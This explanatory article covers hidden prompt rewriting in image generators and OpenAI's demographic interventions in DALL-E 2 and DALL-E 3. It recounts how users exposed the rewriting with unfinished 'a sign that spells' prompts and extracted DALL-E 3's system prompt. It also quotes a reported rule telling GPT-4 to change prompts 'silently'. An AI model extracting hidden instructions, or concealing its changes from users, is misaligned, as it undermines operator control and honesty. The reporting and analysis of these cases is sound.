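# Hidden Prompt Rewriting in Generative AI: Undisclosed Defaults and the Correction of Dataset Bias

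## How image generators fill in what a request leaves out

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In many products, other software, now usually a language model, rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. One purpose of this prompt rewriting is to counter biases that image models learn from their training data, such as portraying nearly every scientist as a man. Companies have often rewritten prompts without telling users, who often could not read the new text or turn the rewriting off.

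### From request to picture

When a user types "a photo of a firefighter", a language model first rewrites the request by following a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. The revised prompt is usually much longer. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a study of how such instructions affect the people in generated images, gives an example in which "a cab driver" is expanded to include a vintage taxi, midday sun, a worn leather jacket and "golden light on his weathered face". A rewritten firefighter prompt might similarly add smoke, a helmet under one arm and the pronoun "he", even though the user did not specify a gender.

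The image model then turns the revised prompt into a picture. A diffusion model, one common type, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. Each run starts from different noise, so sending the same prompt for a firefighter a hundred times produces a hundred different pictures. A single picture therefore shows almost nothing about a model's tendencies, and researchers have to generate many and count how often a feature appears.

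The user didn't specify the firefighter's sex, age or ancestry. A sentence can easily leave these out. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) note in *Online images amplify gender bias* that a sentence about a doctor need not mention gender, while a picture of one immediately gives the viewer cues to it. Unless a breathing mask hides the face, a photorealistic firefighter has to look like a man or a woman of some age and skin colour. A request like this is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the picture must show.

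Image generators also choose how attractive people look when a prompt doesn't specify it. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters scored faces from 23 of the generators, and for each of the 23 they rated the faces more attractive, on average, than photographs of real people.

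When a request doesn't specify a person's sex, either the rewriting step or the image model fills it in. If the revised prompt contains "his", the rewriting step has already set the sex. If the revised prompt still gives no indication, the image model fills it in from patterns in its training. Adding detail about the scene does little to change these defaults. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, generated 66,240 images of people in 92 jobs with four models, sometimes placing the person in a setting unrelated to the job. The demographic cues associated with each job mostly stayed the same, even though the camera framing and scenery changed.

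### What the models supply

Developers train image models on captioned pictures, largely from the web, that do not show groups of people in their true proportions. Dataset bias is a skew in the training data that the model reproduces or enlarges in its output. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, compared 10,000 pictures of "a person" from the model Stable Diffusion XL with 88,714 images from its training data. Men and women were equally common in the training sample, yet 65% of the generated people were men. White people made up 47% of the generated people, compared with 63% of those in the training sample. The data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a developer who balanced it perfectly might still release a skewed model.

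The early audits are dated, but they shaped the debate. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues asked three systems for portraits of people in 146 occupations and ran captioning software on the results. Women hold about 47% of these jobs in US labour statistics, but among captions that mentioned a gender, they made up 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, Black people make up 22% of the real workforce on average, but under 5% of DALL-E 2's images fell into the visual groups that the researchers associated with them.

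*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) summarizes the other much-cited 2023 audit, in which Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts mentioning jobs or character traits, but no demographics, produced images that exaggerated existing gender and racial gaps. Explicitly asking for images that went against the stereotype had limited effect.

Balestrio's own audit covers two commercial generators as they stood in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It used four minimal prompts, "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic". Of 3,200 faces, classification software labelled 96.4% white. Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's model produced men in 99.2% of cases for "a human being" but women in 72.5% for "someone", although most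 English speakers would treat the two phrases as nearly the same request. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Google and 31.7 for OpenAI.

Face classifiers make mistakes, and Balestrio treats their labels as consistent proxies, not as the truth, but the errors would have to be enormous to explain a split like that. Balestrio could also observe only the prompts and the resulting images, so the figures reflect the combined effect of the image model and any prompt rewriting behind each company's interface. Luccioni's team similarly could not rule out that the DALL-E 2 service was altering their prompts before they reached the model.

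For *EmergencyBias* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models for scenes of fires, floods, falls and accidents without specifying who was in them. About 86% of the people in danger in the images were male, 8% were older and 5% had dark skin. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was the least skewed of the seven.

### Skewed compared with what?

How skewed the generated firefighters appear depends on the baseline. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion with this phrasing and four others, and between 94% and 100% of the firefighters came out male. That is far from an even split but only slightly above the share in the US workforce, where 92% of firefighters are men. The models failed more clearly on "scientist", where 82% to 99% of the generated images showed men, against 52% in the workforce statistics. Racial skew can also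 vary by profession. In tests by AlDahoul and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL's firefighters were predominantly Black, while white faces led in most of the other professions.

Anyone who wants to correct a model therefore needs a target distribution, the mix of people that an underspecified request should produce over many images. Researchers do not agree on one. Tang and colleagues measure distance from an even split, while Gupta and Brown also compare images with labour statistics. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, use US census data but do not call it the right target, because they regard the meaning of "unbiased" as a normative question. They seem right, since labour statistics reflect past exclusion, an even split does not match the staff of any actual fire station, and US figures are an odd standard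 for a user in Lagos or Seoul.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of faces generated by Western and Chinese models, reports that several Chinese models default to white faces much as Western ones do. However, Hunyuan, also a Chinese model, drew about 90% Asian faces from neutral prompts. A developer can evidently aim a model's defaults at a particular population, but still has to choose which one.

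### Whether skewed pictures change minds

Critics allege that image generators do harm because pictures teach people who belongs in a job, and generators now produce such pictures in vast numbers. Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether pictures have this effect, using ordinary web images. They had 423 Americans look up occupations on Google, some through image search and some through news text, and then rate how strongly they associated each job with men or women on a scale from −1 to 1. The image group's associations were stronger by 0.06. The text group did not differ from a control group that had searched for things like apples and guitars.

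In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, 85% of which depicted white men. The images appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% of the time afterwards. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

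Both effects are real but modest. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether theirs lasts, so it remains an inference that an effect produced by a few minutes in an experiment would change society. Conversely, AlDahoul and colleagues found that viewing a more inclusive set of generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, with no sign that labelling the images as AI-made mattered. That is probably the best empirical argument for correcting the skew, but it also means that a developer who corrects it is influencing what viewers believe.

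### Where a developer can step in

A developer can intervene at roughly four points. The earliest is the training data, where changes are slow and can backfire. Luccioni and colleagues recount that the makers of DALL-E 2 filtered explicit images out of the data, found that this made the bias worse, and needed a further fix.

Developers can also change the model itself. AlDahoul and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL on twelve sets of images, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes. Each round of tuning produced a small set of add-on weights, the numbers that determine how the model draws. For each request, their software picks one set of weights at random, in proportions the operator chooses. The resulting images showed men and women in almost exactly equal numbers, including in professions that the tuning had not covered. The method requires access to the model's internals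 and twelve rounds of training, and each new model needs further training.

A developer can also generate extra pictures and discard some, without changing the model. If a model draws 97 of every 100 firefighters as men, it would take about 33 pictures on average to get one woman, which would waste a lot of computing.

Rewriting is the remaining place, and the arithmetic shows its appeal. Suppose a rule adds "female" to half of all firefighter requests and leaves the rest untouched. Suppose also that the same model obeys the word whenever it appears. The share of women is then

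0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.515,

or just over half. A developer who preferred the real American figure of 8% would add the word to about one request in twenty. Nobody has to retrain anything. The rule works on a model whose internals are out of reach, it covers any trait that has a name, and a developer can change it in an afternoon. AlDahoul and colleagues also tried putting the language model GPT-4 into the process, and this too cut the racial and gender skew drastically.

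The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the model will follow the prompt. Bianchi's result on counter-stereotypes suggests that earlier models, at least, did not always do so. The rule also has to recognise when a detail missing from the prompt is already fixed by the facts. A user who asks for the crew of a particular fire engine in 1910 may not describe their faces, but the crew were real people whose appearance is a matter of historical fact.

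### Four reasons to rewrite

Demographic balance is only one purpose of rewriting, and the same step in the pipeline may serve several at once.

The most obvious purpose of rewriting a prompt is to improve picture quality. Image models tend to do better with fifty words than with the three a user might type, so the language model adds details about lighting, clothing and camera style. The cab driver's leather jacket is one such detail. Most users would presumably welcome these additions if they knew about them, unless a detail contradicted what they had in mind.

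Safety is another reason to rewrite prompts. A rewriting step can remove a request for gore or nudity and let the model generate the rest of the picture, where a plain filter would refuse the whole request. Luccioni and colleagues warn that crude keyword filters on prompts could do the most harm to groups that are already marginalized, as such filters have done elsewhere.

Rewriting for copyright works similarly, for instance by replacing the name of a living artist or a cartoon character with a general description. The developer does this mainly to protect itself and third parties, and the user gets something other than what they asked for.

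A single picture can be ugly, indecent or infringing, but imbalance exists only across many pictures, usually made for many different users. One picture of a male firefighter, for example, is not unbalanced. A developer who adds a diversity instruction, meaning text that widens the range of people shown, changes one user's picture to balance a larger set that this user never sees.

The purposes also overlap. A rewrite meant only to add detail put the word "his" into the cab driver's prompt, so rewriting can add bias of its own even when no one intends a demographic result.

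### Defaults that nobody can see

In research on choice, a default is what happens when a person makes no explicit choice. For example, an office printer may use both sides of the paper unless someone changes the setting. The default effect is people's tendency to end up with an option because it is the default. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any options or changing the incentives much. Two-sided printing is a nudge if the office manager made it the default to save paper.

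Disclosure means telling users that rewriting occurs, what rule it follows, or how it changed their own prompt. A company could easily disclose that rewriting occurs without disclosing the rule or the changes. An override is a user's ability to edit, reverse or switch off the rewriting.

Anyone who types "a photo of a firefighter" gets a default whatever the developer does. Even without prompt rewriting, the training data and the model's quirks determine the details of the person that the request leaves out, and Balestrio shows how arbitrary the results can be. A developer that knows about the skew and leaves it in place has therefore also chosen a default.

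An office worker whose printer defaults to double-sided can see the text on both sides of the sheet and look for the setting. But a user who asks for a firefighter and gets a picture of a woman in a helmet cannot tell from the picture whether she is there by chance, because of a tendency of the model, or because a rule added a word to the prompt. The user can try again with "a male firefighter" and will probably get one. This is a sort of override, but it works only for traits the user thinks to mention, and it does not reveal that a rule exists. The user also has no way to find out what the model would draw without any added words.

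A hidden rewrite thus resembles a default, but people can normally notice a default and choose something else. Can a developer justify the rewrite without giving them that ability? If not, how much disclosure and what kind of override would be enough?

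## DALL-E 2 in 2022: demographic words added to requests

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group of testers in April 2022, and some soon reported biased images. On 18 July, OpenAI announced "a new technique" to make the people in its images "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

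Two days later, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) repeated the description with "CEO" as the example. In the same post, OpenAI introduced paid credits, gave users commercial rights to their images and promised to invite a million people from the waiting list.

### What OpenAI left out

In the two posts, OpenAI explained that it was intervening, why, and which kind of prompt triggered the intervention. It did not disclose that the technique changed the user's words, which words it added, or how often. The phrase "system level" could mean many things. Offert and Phan (2022) point out in *A Sign That Spells* that a user who saw more varied people after 18 July could only assume, wrongly, that OpenAI had greatly improved its sampling or had corrected the model itself.

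The 12-fold figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, the number of people it asked or what counted as diverse. A rise from 1% of users to 12% would fit the figure, as would a rise from 8% to 96%.

A full description of the method can be short. AlDahoul and colleagues published the exact instruction they gave GPT-4 for their own version. GPT-4 uses it to determine whether the prompt includes a profession, who is practising it, whether the prompt mentions any country, nationality, race or ethnicity, and what the subject's gender is. If the race or gender is missing, the system inserts one at random.

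### Signs with unexpected words

Users began to work out OpenAI's method on the day of the announcement. Andy Baio, posting on Twitter, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". According to Offert and Phan, the resulting images showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female".

The trick works because the meaning of the added word depends on the text before it. Suppose the software adds "female" to the end of every prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of a firefighter", the word describes the firefighter, and the model draws a woman. But when the word follows "a person holding a sign that says", it becomes the sign's text, so the model writes it on the sign.

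New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes three such prompts that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried. The first, "a person holding a sign that says", produced an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A pixel-art version produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The third asked for a stick figure in front of a text sign and produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

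This is strong evidence. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt. DALL-E 2 also often misspelled words by putting the right letters in the wrong order, so it seems unlikely that it would repeatedly produce readable demographic terms by chance. Protest placards in the training data might explain some political words on signs, but they would more likely lead to slogans than to the single word "FEMALE". The people in Zhang's pictures also matched their signs, as expected if the same word influenced both.

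The tests show much less about how often OpenAI added words. People share striking results and have little reason to post a sign full of gibberish, and the published accounts give examples without the number of attempts. A sign with no demographic word also doesn't show that OpenAI left the prompt alone, because the software might have inserted the word earlier in the sentence, where it would describe the person and not appear on the sign.

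An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The reported reply did not include a list of words or the share of prompts affected, and OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests. It is also unclear how literally to take the weights. About three in five people live in Asia, so applying them strictly would make most firefighters Asian when the prompt did not specify a race.

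The rule may also have overridden ethnicities that users specified. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, one participant linked to results for "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the character apparently was no longer Italian. This is a single second-hand example, but it is plausible because software that looks only for words like "white" or "Asian" would miss "Italian". The instruction that AlDahoul's team wrote also checks for countries and nationalities.

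### How many requests need an extra word

A developer who wants an even split between men and women can calculate what share of prompts to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a model's "firefighter" images show women, that software adds "female" to a share q of the prompts, and that the model always shows a woman when the word is added. Women then make up 0.05 + 0.95q of the images. An even split requires q to be about 0.47, which leaves more than half of the prompts as users typed them.

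OpenAI's rule was probably different, since Zhang's "BLACK MALE" caption suggests it added male words too. Suppose the software adds "male" or "female", with equal probability, to a share r of the prompts. The share of women among the firefighters is then 0.5r + 0.05(1 − r), which reaches 50% only if every prompt gets a word. If half of the prompts get one, the share is 27.5%.

Models also don't always produce the gender stated in a prompt. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion with prompts that stated a gender. At least 5% of DALL-E 2's images for prompts such as "female security guard" showed men. With that error rate, the share of women in the first example becomes 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), and q has to rise slightly, from 0.47 to 0.5. Stable Diffusion needed a much larger correction for some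 jobs. Its images for "a male administrative assistant" showed women 60% of the time, so a developer who added "male" to every such request would still get men in only 40% of the images.

A user cannot detect any of this from one picture. DALL-E 2 returned four images per prompt, and at the invented 5% rate about one set in five would include a woman even without a rule. The difference becomes clear with twenty images, which would include about one woman without the rule and about ten with a rule that produces an even split. But the user would have to know the old rate, and someone who joined after 18 July had never seen the old results. One participant in the forum thread, who used DALL-E for storyboards, had noticed that the ethnicity of some characters seemed random.

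Even an exact count of the people in the pictures would show only that the pictures had changed. A retrained model could produce the same mix of people as a rewritten prompt, so finding the cause took other evidence, such as the prompts that left a sign's wording unfinished.

Naik and Nushi used OpenAI's API and found almost no women in DALL-E 2's images of CEOs. In 72% of the occupations they tested, the images included no Black people. Luccioni and colleagues also found a heavy skew toward men in early 2023. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technique, which the company had advertised with the example of a CEO. The technique may not have covered the API, or it may have had little effect there, and outsiders could not easily tell which. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the lack of transparency made it hard for the public to judge how much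 bias such models had inherited.

### Changing the request instead of the model

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI's technique fixed "the user" and left the model unchanged. An image model learns to represent pictures and descriptions as points in a space of numerical features, where "firefighter" might lie close to images of white men. Adding "Black" or "female" to the prompt moves the request to another point but doesn't change the associations the model learned, so whiteness remains the default for prompts without such a word.

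They see a political shift in this, because the company treats its model as a finished picture of visual culture and the user's wording as the part to improve. They also call the technique "primarily self-serving", since it coincided with the commercial launch. Paid credits did arrive two days after the announcement. But a company about to admit a million people would want to fix an embarrassing fault first whatever its motives, so the timing is weak evidence for their claim.

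Good evidence supports the technical part of their argument. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that DALL-E's images of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, but other stereotypes remained. For "an African man standing next to a house", DALL-E drew a simpler and more worn-down house than for an American man. The prompt already specifies the man's ethnicity and sex, so a rule that only fills in missing details has nothing to add. When Bianchi's team asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to someone else. The team chose these examples because they were striking, so they are evidence that the stereotypes persisted, but not of how common the stereotypes were.

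An added word can also introduce a new skew. When Naik and Nushi asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of an announcer", it drew mostly men. Adding "female" produced women, but most of them looked East Asian. For most jobs, images also looked less like real photographs when the prompt named the sex that the model seldom drew by default. Adding "female" to a user's request for a firefighter might therefore have made the image less realistic.

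Offert and Phan are less convincing when they say that the bias is not a statistical error and that the model accurately portrays the whiteness of Western visual culture. Their claim is about race, but at least some of the gender skew probably came from the data filtering that Luccioni and colleagues describe. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that an earlier model drew more men than women for "a ceo" when trained on unfiltered data, and almost only men when trained on filtered data. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%.

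### The case for a quick fix

The filtering episode also helps explain why a developer might add words to requests. To undo the filters' effect, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate how likely each image was to come from the unfiltered data. It then gave more weight to the kinds of images the filters had made rarer and trained the model further. This brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" back to within about 1% of their original values. But this only restored the skew of the original data, and OpenAI called removing that skew a "difficult sociotechnical task" that it was still studying.

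A participant in the forum thread wanted OpenAI to build a better dataset instead. This would address Offert and Phan's objection, but DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and users would have kept getting the same kinds of images while OpenAI rebuilt the dataset. Adding a word to a request takes almost no effort and works immediately.

Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, defended the technique in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. She called it a "band-aid" because the bias was still in the system, but also "better than nothing" because people see only the output. According to The Daily Beast, DALL-E 2's images of CEOs showed almost exclusively white men before the update and were much more diverse afterwards.

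*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested a more elaborate version, in which language models rewrote the whole prompt. The share of people of colour in images for job prompts rose from 25.4% to about 55% with three of the four language models tested, and to 47.5% with the fourth, Llama. The sample was small, with 14 prompts and four images for each. Rewrites that described specific visible traits often worked better than those that just included the word "diverse".

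Fiesler's defence applies to people who look at the pictures, but not to every use of the model. Naik and Nushi note that other software can use a model's internal representations for tasks such as classification. In those cases there may be no prompt to rewrite, and the original associations carry over.

Adding words was therefore a reasonable stopgap in 2022, though it would have been just as quick and inexpensive if OpenAI had told users about it. OpenAI continued to modify prompts in DALL-E 3, where a language model rewrote users' requests. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes tests of whether the system added details about gender and race to the right prompts.

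## DALL-E 3 and ChatGPT: a language model rewrites the request

With DALL-E 2, OpenAI added a word or two to requests that the image model could already handle. DALL-E 3, launched in October 2023, worked best with a full paragraph of description. Few users type one, so OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write it for them.

Betker, Goh and colleagues explain how this need arose in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Image models learn from web captions, which often leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen or the number of objects in a scene. Some captions are just advertisements, and one photograph of a jar of rhubarb was captioned "23 (19 of 30) 1200". The OpenAI team trained a separate model to write long, detailed captions for the training pictures, then trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones.

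A model trained this way gives worse results when a prompt looks unlike its training captions. GPT-4 reduces this mismatch by expanding short prompts, which Betker and colleagues call "upsampling". For example, it turned "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a scene with a sunlit field, tattered clothing and a piercing call. Another model checked DALL-E 3's images against a standard set of test prompts and judged 70.4% correct when the prompts were left short and 81.0% when they were expanded.

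Rewriting was therefore part of how DALL-E 3 worked, and a user who avoided it would have gotten somewhat worse images. A paragraph about a firefighter usually describes the firefighter, so OpenAI had to decide how GPT-4 should describe people.

### "Grounding" people

In the system card for DALL-E 3, a document describing the model's risks and the safeguards against them, OpenAI reports on a trial of an early version with a small number of users. The people in the images these users generated were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe people more diversely.

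OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" when it is specific enough for the image model to follow closely. For example, "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies the cat's colour and the kind of music, which "a cat dancing to music" leaves open. In prompts about people, grounding meant adding attributes such as ancestry and sex, and OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to add them only where the user had left them out.

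OpenAI also relaxed the broad filters that had skewed DALL-E 2's training data toward men, and relied more on narrow ones. According to OpenAI, this reduced the model's bias against drawing women. The change may help explain why the early images skewed toward women.

The same rewriting step removed the names of public figures. In OpenAI's examples, "Kim Jong-un" became "a political leader" and "Lebron James" became "a professional basketball player". Replacing a name this way can remove demographic information that the user's prompt had supplied. "A professional basketball player" doesn't specify ancestry, so GPT-4 or the image model has to choose it. GPT-4 did not handle all names the same way, since the new prompt for Nelson Mandela kept the words "elderly black politician".

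### Potato kings and a violinist

OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may alter the meaning of a prompt, carry biases of its own and fail to match what an individual user wants. Early versions sometimes added too much description, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. For a test image about tiny potato kings ruling a kingdom of potato farms, one rewritten prompt included "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles alongside the potato citizens. GPT-4 had applied an instruction about people to a picture that didn't need any people.

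A single added word can have side effects. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one described him as Japanese. The image model changed the man's ethnicity, but it also changed the blurred background. When GPT-4 adds a word to specify a person's ancestry, it may therefore also change the country where the scene appears to be set.

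Another example used a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar, which gave the man's ancestry but not the woman's. The model drew the woman as Asian when the prompt described the man as Asian, but her appearance did not follow his when it described him as African. So some words about one person can determine how another person looks. OpenAI shows only a few pictures for each prompt, enough to establish that this happens but not how often.

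The violinist example is a good reason to describe everyone in a picture separately, but the potato kings example favors less description. More detail also didn't remove every stereotype. DALL-E 3 commonly drew blind people with covered eyes and deaf people with covered ears, although OpenAI's long example prompts never mentioned coverings.

### How close OpenAI came to its own ideal

OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting. It used either the original or the tuned instructions, and in some versions it had a language model rewrite the prompt a second time. OpenAI reports these scores:

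| Instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (used at launch) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's "idealized behavior", and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. They appear to measure the rewritten prompts, not the finished images, since OpenAI describes its demographic tests as checking whether the system added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of the images were fair, and the image model could still have ignored some of the added words.

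Tuning the instructions raised the score by only 3.2 points. A second rewrite helped much more, even with the original instructions. The best combination tested scored 16.3 points above the starting point, but OpenAI launched with about a fifth of that gain.

OpenAI attributes this choice to trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. That is plausible, since a second rewrite makes every user wait for another language model before the drawing starts. But the best score came from a version of GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4, and OpenAI didn't publish the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay would have been.

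In these tests, "accuracy" meant agreement with OpenAI's own guidelines, which the card doesn't include. Someone who thinks OpenAI was aiming for the wrong mix of people would consider a score of 77.1 worse than one of 60.8.

### The rule that users reported

OpenAI did its tuning through a plain-English rule in the system prompt. Users soon published what appeared to be the rule's text, though OpenAI did not confirm it. *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, published by The Decoder, includes an early version. The wording was the same for different accounts, which The Decoder takes as a sign that ChatGPT had not made it up.

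This version required GPT-4 to include "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms" and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. GPT-4 was also not to change memes, the origins of fictional characters or unseen people. The text made no explicit exception for real historical groups, although a general instruction to keep the prompt's original intent might have covered some of them.

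The text gave ChatGPT inconsistent instructions about what to tell the user. One line had it summarize the prompts after making the images, while another forbade it to list or refer to them. GPT-4 also had to change descriptions of real people "silently", even when the user asked for no changes.

By December 2023, the reported rule had a new line requiring GPT-4 to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability". The examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Conitzer and Leben quote this version in a piece for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, and a participant in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, posted the same lines. The two reports support each other, unless one copied from the other.

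The thread began with a developer who asked DALL-E 3, through OpenAI's API, for a picture of a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The API returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture. In the rewrite, Kate became a "Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous", and her friends became a Hispanic boy, a Black boy, a South Asian girl and a Middle-Eastern girl. GPT-4 seems to have removed Kate's name as if she were a celebrity.

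The children's descents don't look like random draws. If GPT-4 had picked one of the six labels independently for each child, the chance that all five would differ is

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / 6⁵ ≈ 0.09.

It seems more likely that GPT-4 spread the labels across the group, although one example can't prove this. Language models also tend to be bad at choosing at random, so an instruction to use equal probabilities doesn't guarantee them.

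The developer didn't object to the safety rewriting, but wanted OpenAI to publish the practice so that customers could decide whether to use it. OpenAI had disclosed part of it. Its product page, *About DALL·E 3*, stated that ChatGPT would write "tailored, detailed prompts" and that the company had worked on biases in representation, but not that the prompts might specify people's ancestry. The system card disclosed that OpenAI had tuned the rewriting to make the people in images more diverse. This was more than the company had revealed about DALL-E 2 in 2022, but the card gave neither the rule nor the probabilities.

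In January 2024, Conitzer found that the diversity rule was no longer in the system prompt. He requested pictures of basketball players and of scientists hanging out, and Conitzer and Leben report that the removal had "obvious effects" on the images. They could not tell why OpenAI had removed the rule. The instructions they quote from February 2024 cover artists' styles, private individuals, public figures and copyrighted characters. These instructions suggest to them that OpenAI had become more concerned about legal trouble.

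OpenAI may still have added demographic words elsewhere. It had noted in the system card that ChatGPT and the API sometimes had different safeguards. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 used to depict people from various countries doing five activities. The prompts often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age, with words such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". The study appeared more than a year after Conitzer's discovery, though its images may be older.

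### What "equal probability" leaves open

If GPT-4 had followed the December rule literally and used only the six listed labels, white people would have appeared in one third of the images, because "Caucasian" and "White" mean the same thing in ordinary American usage. Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern and South Asian people would each have appeared in one sixth. East Asians would not have appeared at all, although about a fifth of humanity lives in East Asia.

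The list contained only examples, so GPT-4 could have added other groups. Even in an equal draw, each group's share depends on which groups are listed. If OpenAI had deleted the duplicate, White people's share would have fallen from 33% to 20%, the same as each of the other four groups. Adding "East Asian" would have lowered each group's share to 16.7%, and adding "Southeast Asian" as well would have lowered it to 14.3%.

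The equal draw also conflicts with another line in the reported rule, which required choices "grounded in reality", because few real workforces have equal numbers of people from six groups. It differs, too, from the account OpenAI's spokesperson gave New Scientist in 2022, that the company's weights followed the world's population. If both accounts are right, OpenAI changed its target distribution between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and most users had no way to notice.

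### Four targets for a picture of a doctor

Conitzer and Leben use US doctors to show how much the results depend on the target a developer chooses. Black Americans are about 14% of the US population but only 6% of its doctors. The US Census has five official racial groups, not counting Hispanic ethnicity. If someone asks for 100 images of doctors, a developer could aim for 20 Black doctors to give each group an equal chance, 14 to match the population, or 6 to match the profession. The developer could also leave the model alone, which might produce fewer than 6.

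Even a user who makes only a few pictures would see a difference between these targets. If the draws are independent, a set of four images would include at least one Black doctor 59% of the time with the 20% target, 45% with the 14% target and 22% with the 6% target.

One picture of a white doctor doesn't show a user that the training data is biased, which weakens the argument for leaving the model alone so that its flaws stay visible. The mix of people the model produces by default also doesn't follow from any principle that a developer could defend.

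The case for 6% is that pictures should represent the world as it is, so a person illustrating an article about American hospitals would get a realistic staff. Conitzer and Leben call this equal "qualified" representation. That label makes the present profession sound like a neutral pool, but the 6%, like other labour statistics, reflects past exclusion.

With 14%, the developer shows the world as it ought to be, assuming that every group would enter medicine at the same rate if nothing unfair stood in its way. People can reasonably dispute that assumption for particular jobs. But using 14% avoids giving viewers the impression that a profession belongs to the groups that already dominate it, and it doesn't make the pictures look strange.

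A developer might choose 20% to compensate for past unfairness. But an equal draw ignores group size, so a group that makes up 1% of the population could also receive 20% of the images. Conitzer and Leben find such results suspicious and think the best candidates are a group's share of the population and its share of the profession. They seem right, especially since the 20% depends on the census having five groups. With seven groups, an equal draw would give Black doctors 14.3% of the images, which matches Black people's share of the population only by coincidence.

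All of these figures are American. In Nigeria, matching either the population or the profession would make almost every doctor Black, and in South Korea almost none. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify a country. The language of the request would be a clue, but the instructions that The Decoder published required GPT-4 to translate every description into English, so the image model never received that clue.

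The right figure also depends on the period, so today's 6% would be wrong for an American hospital in 1950. The categories are disputed too. The US Census has counted people of Middle Eastern descent as white, and many of them have objected to this for years. A developer therefore has to choose a place, a date and a set of categories before it can decide whether its images should match the population or the profession. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its own choice might not match the makeup of any "specific culture or geographic region", but it did not explain what it was trying to match.

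### What OpenAI did next

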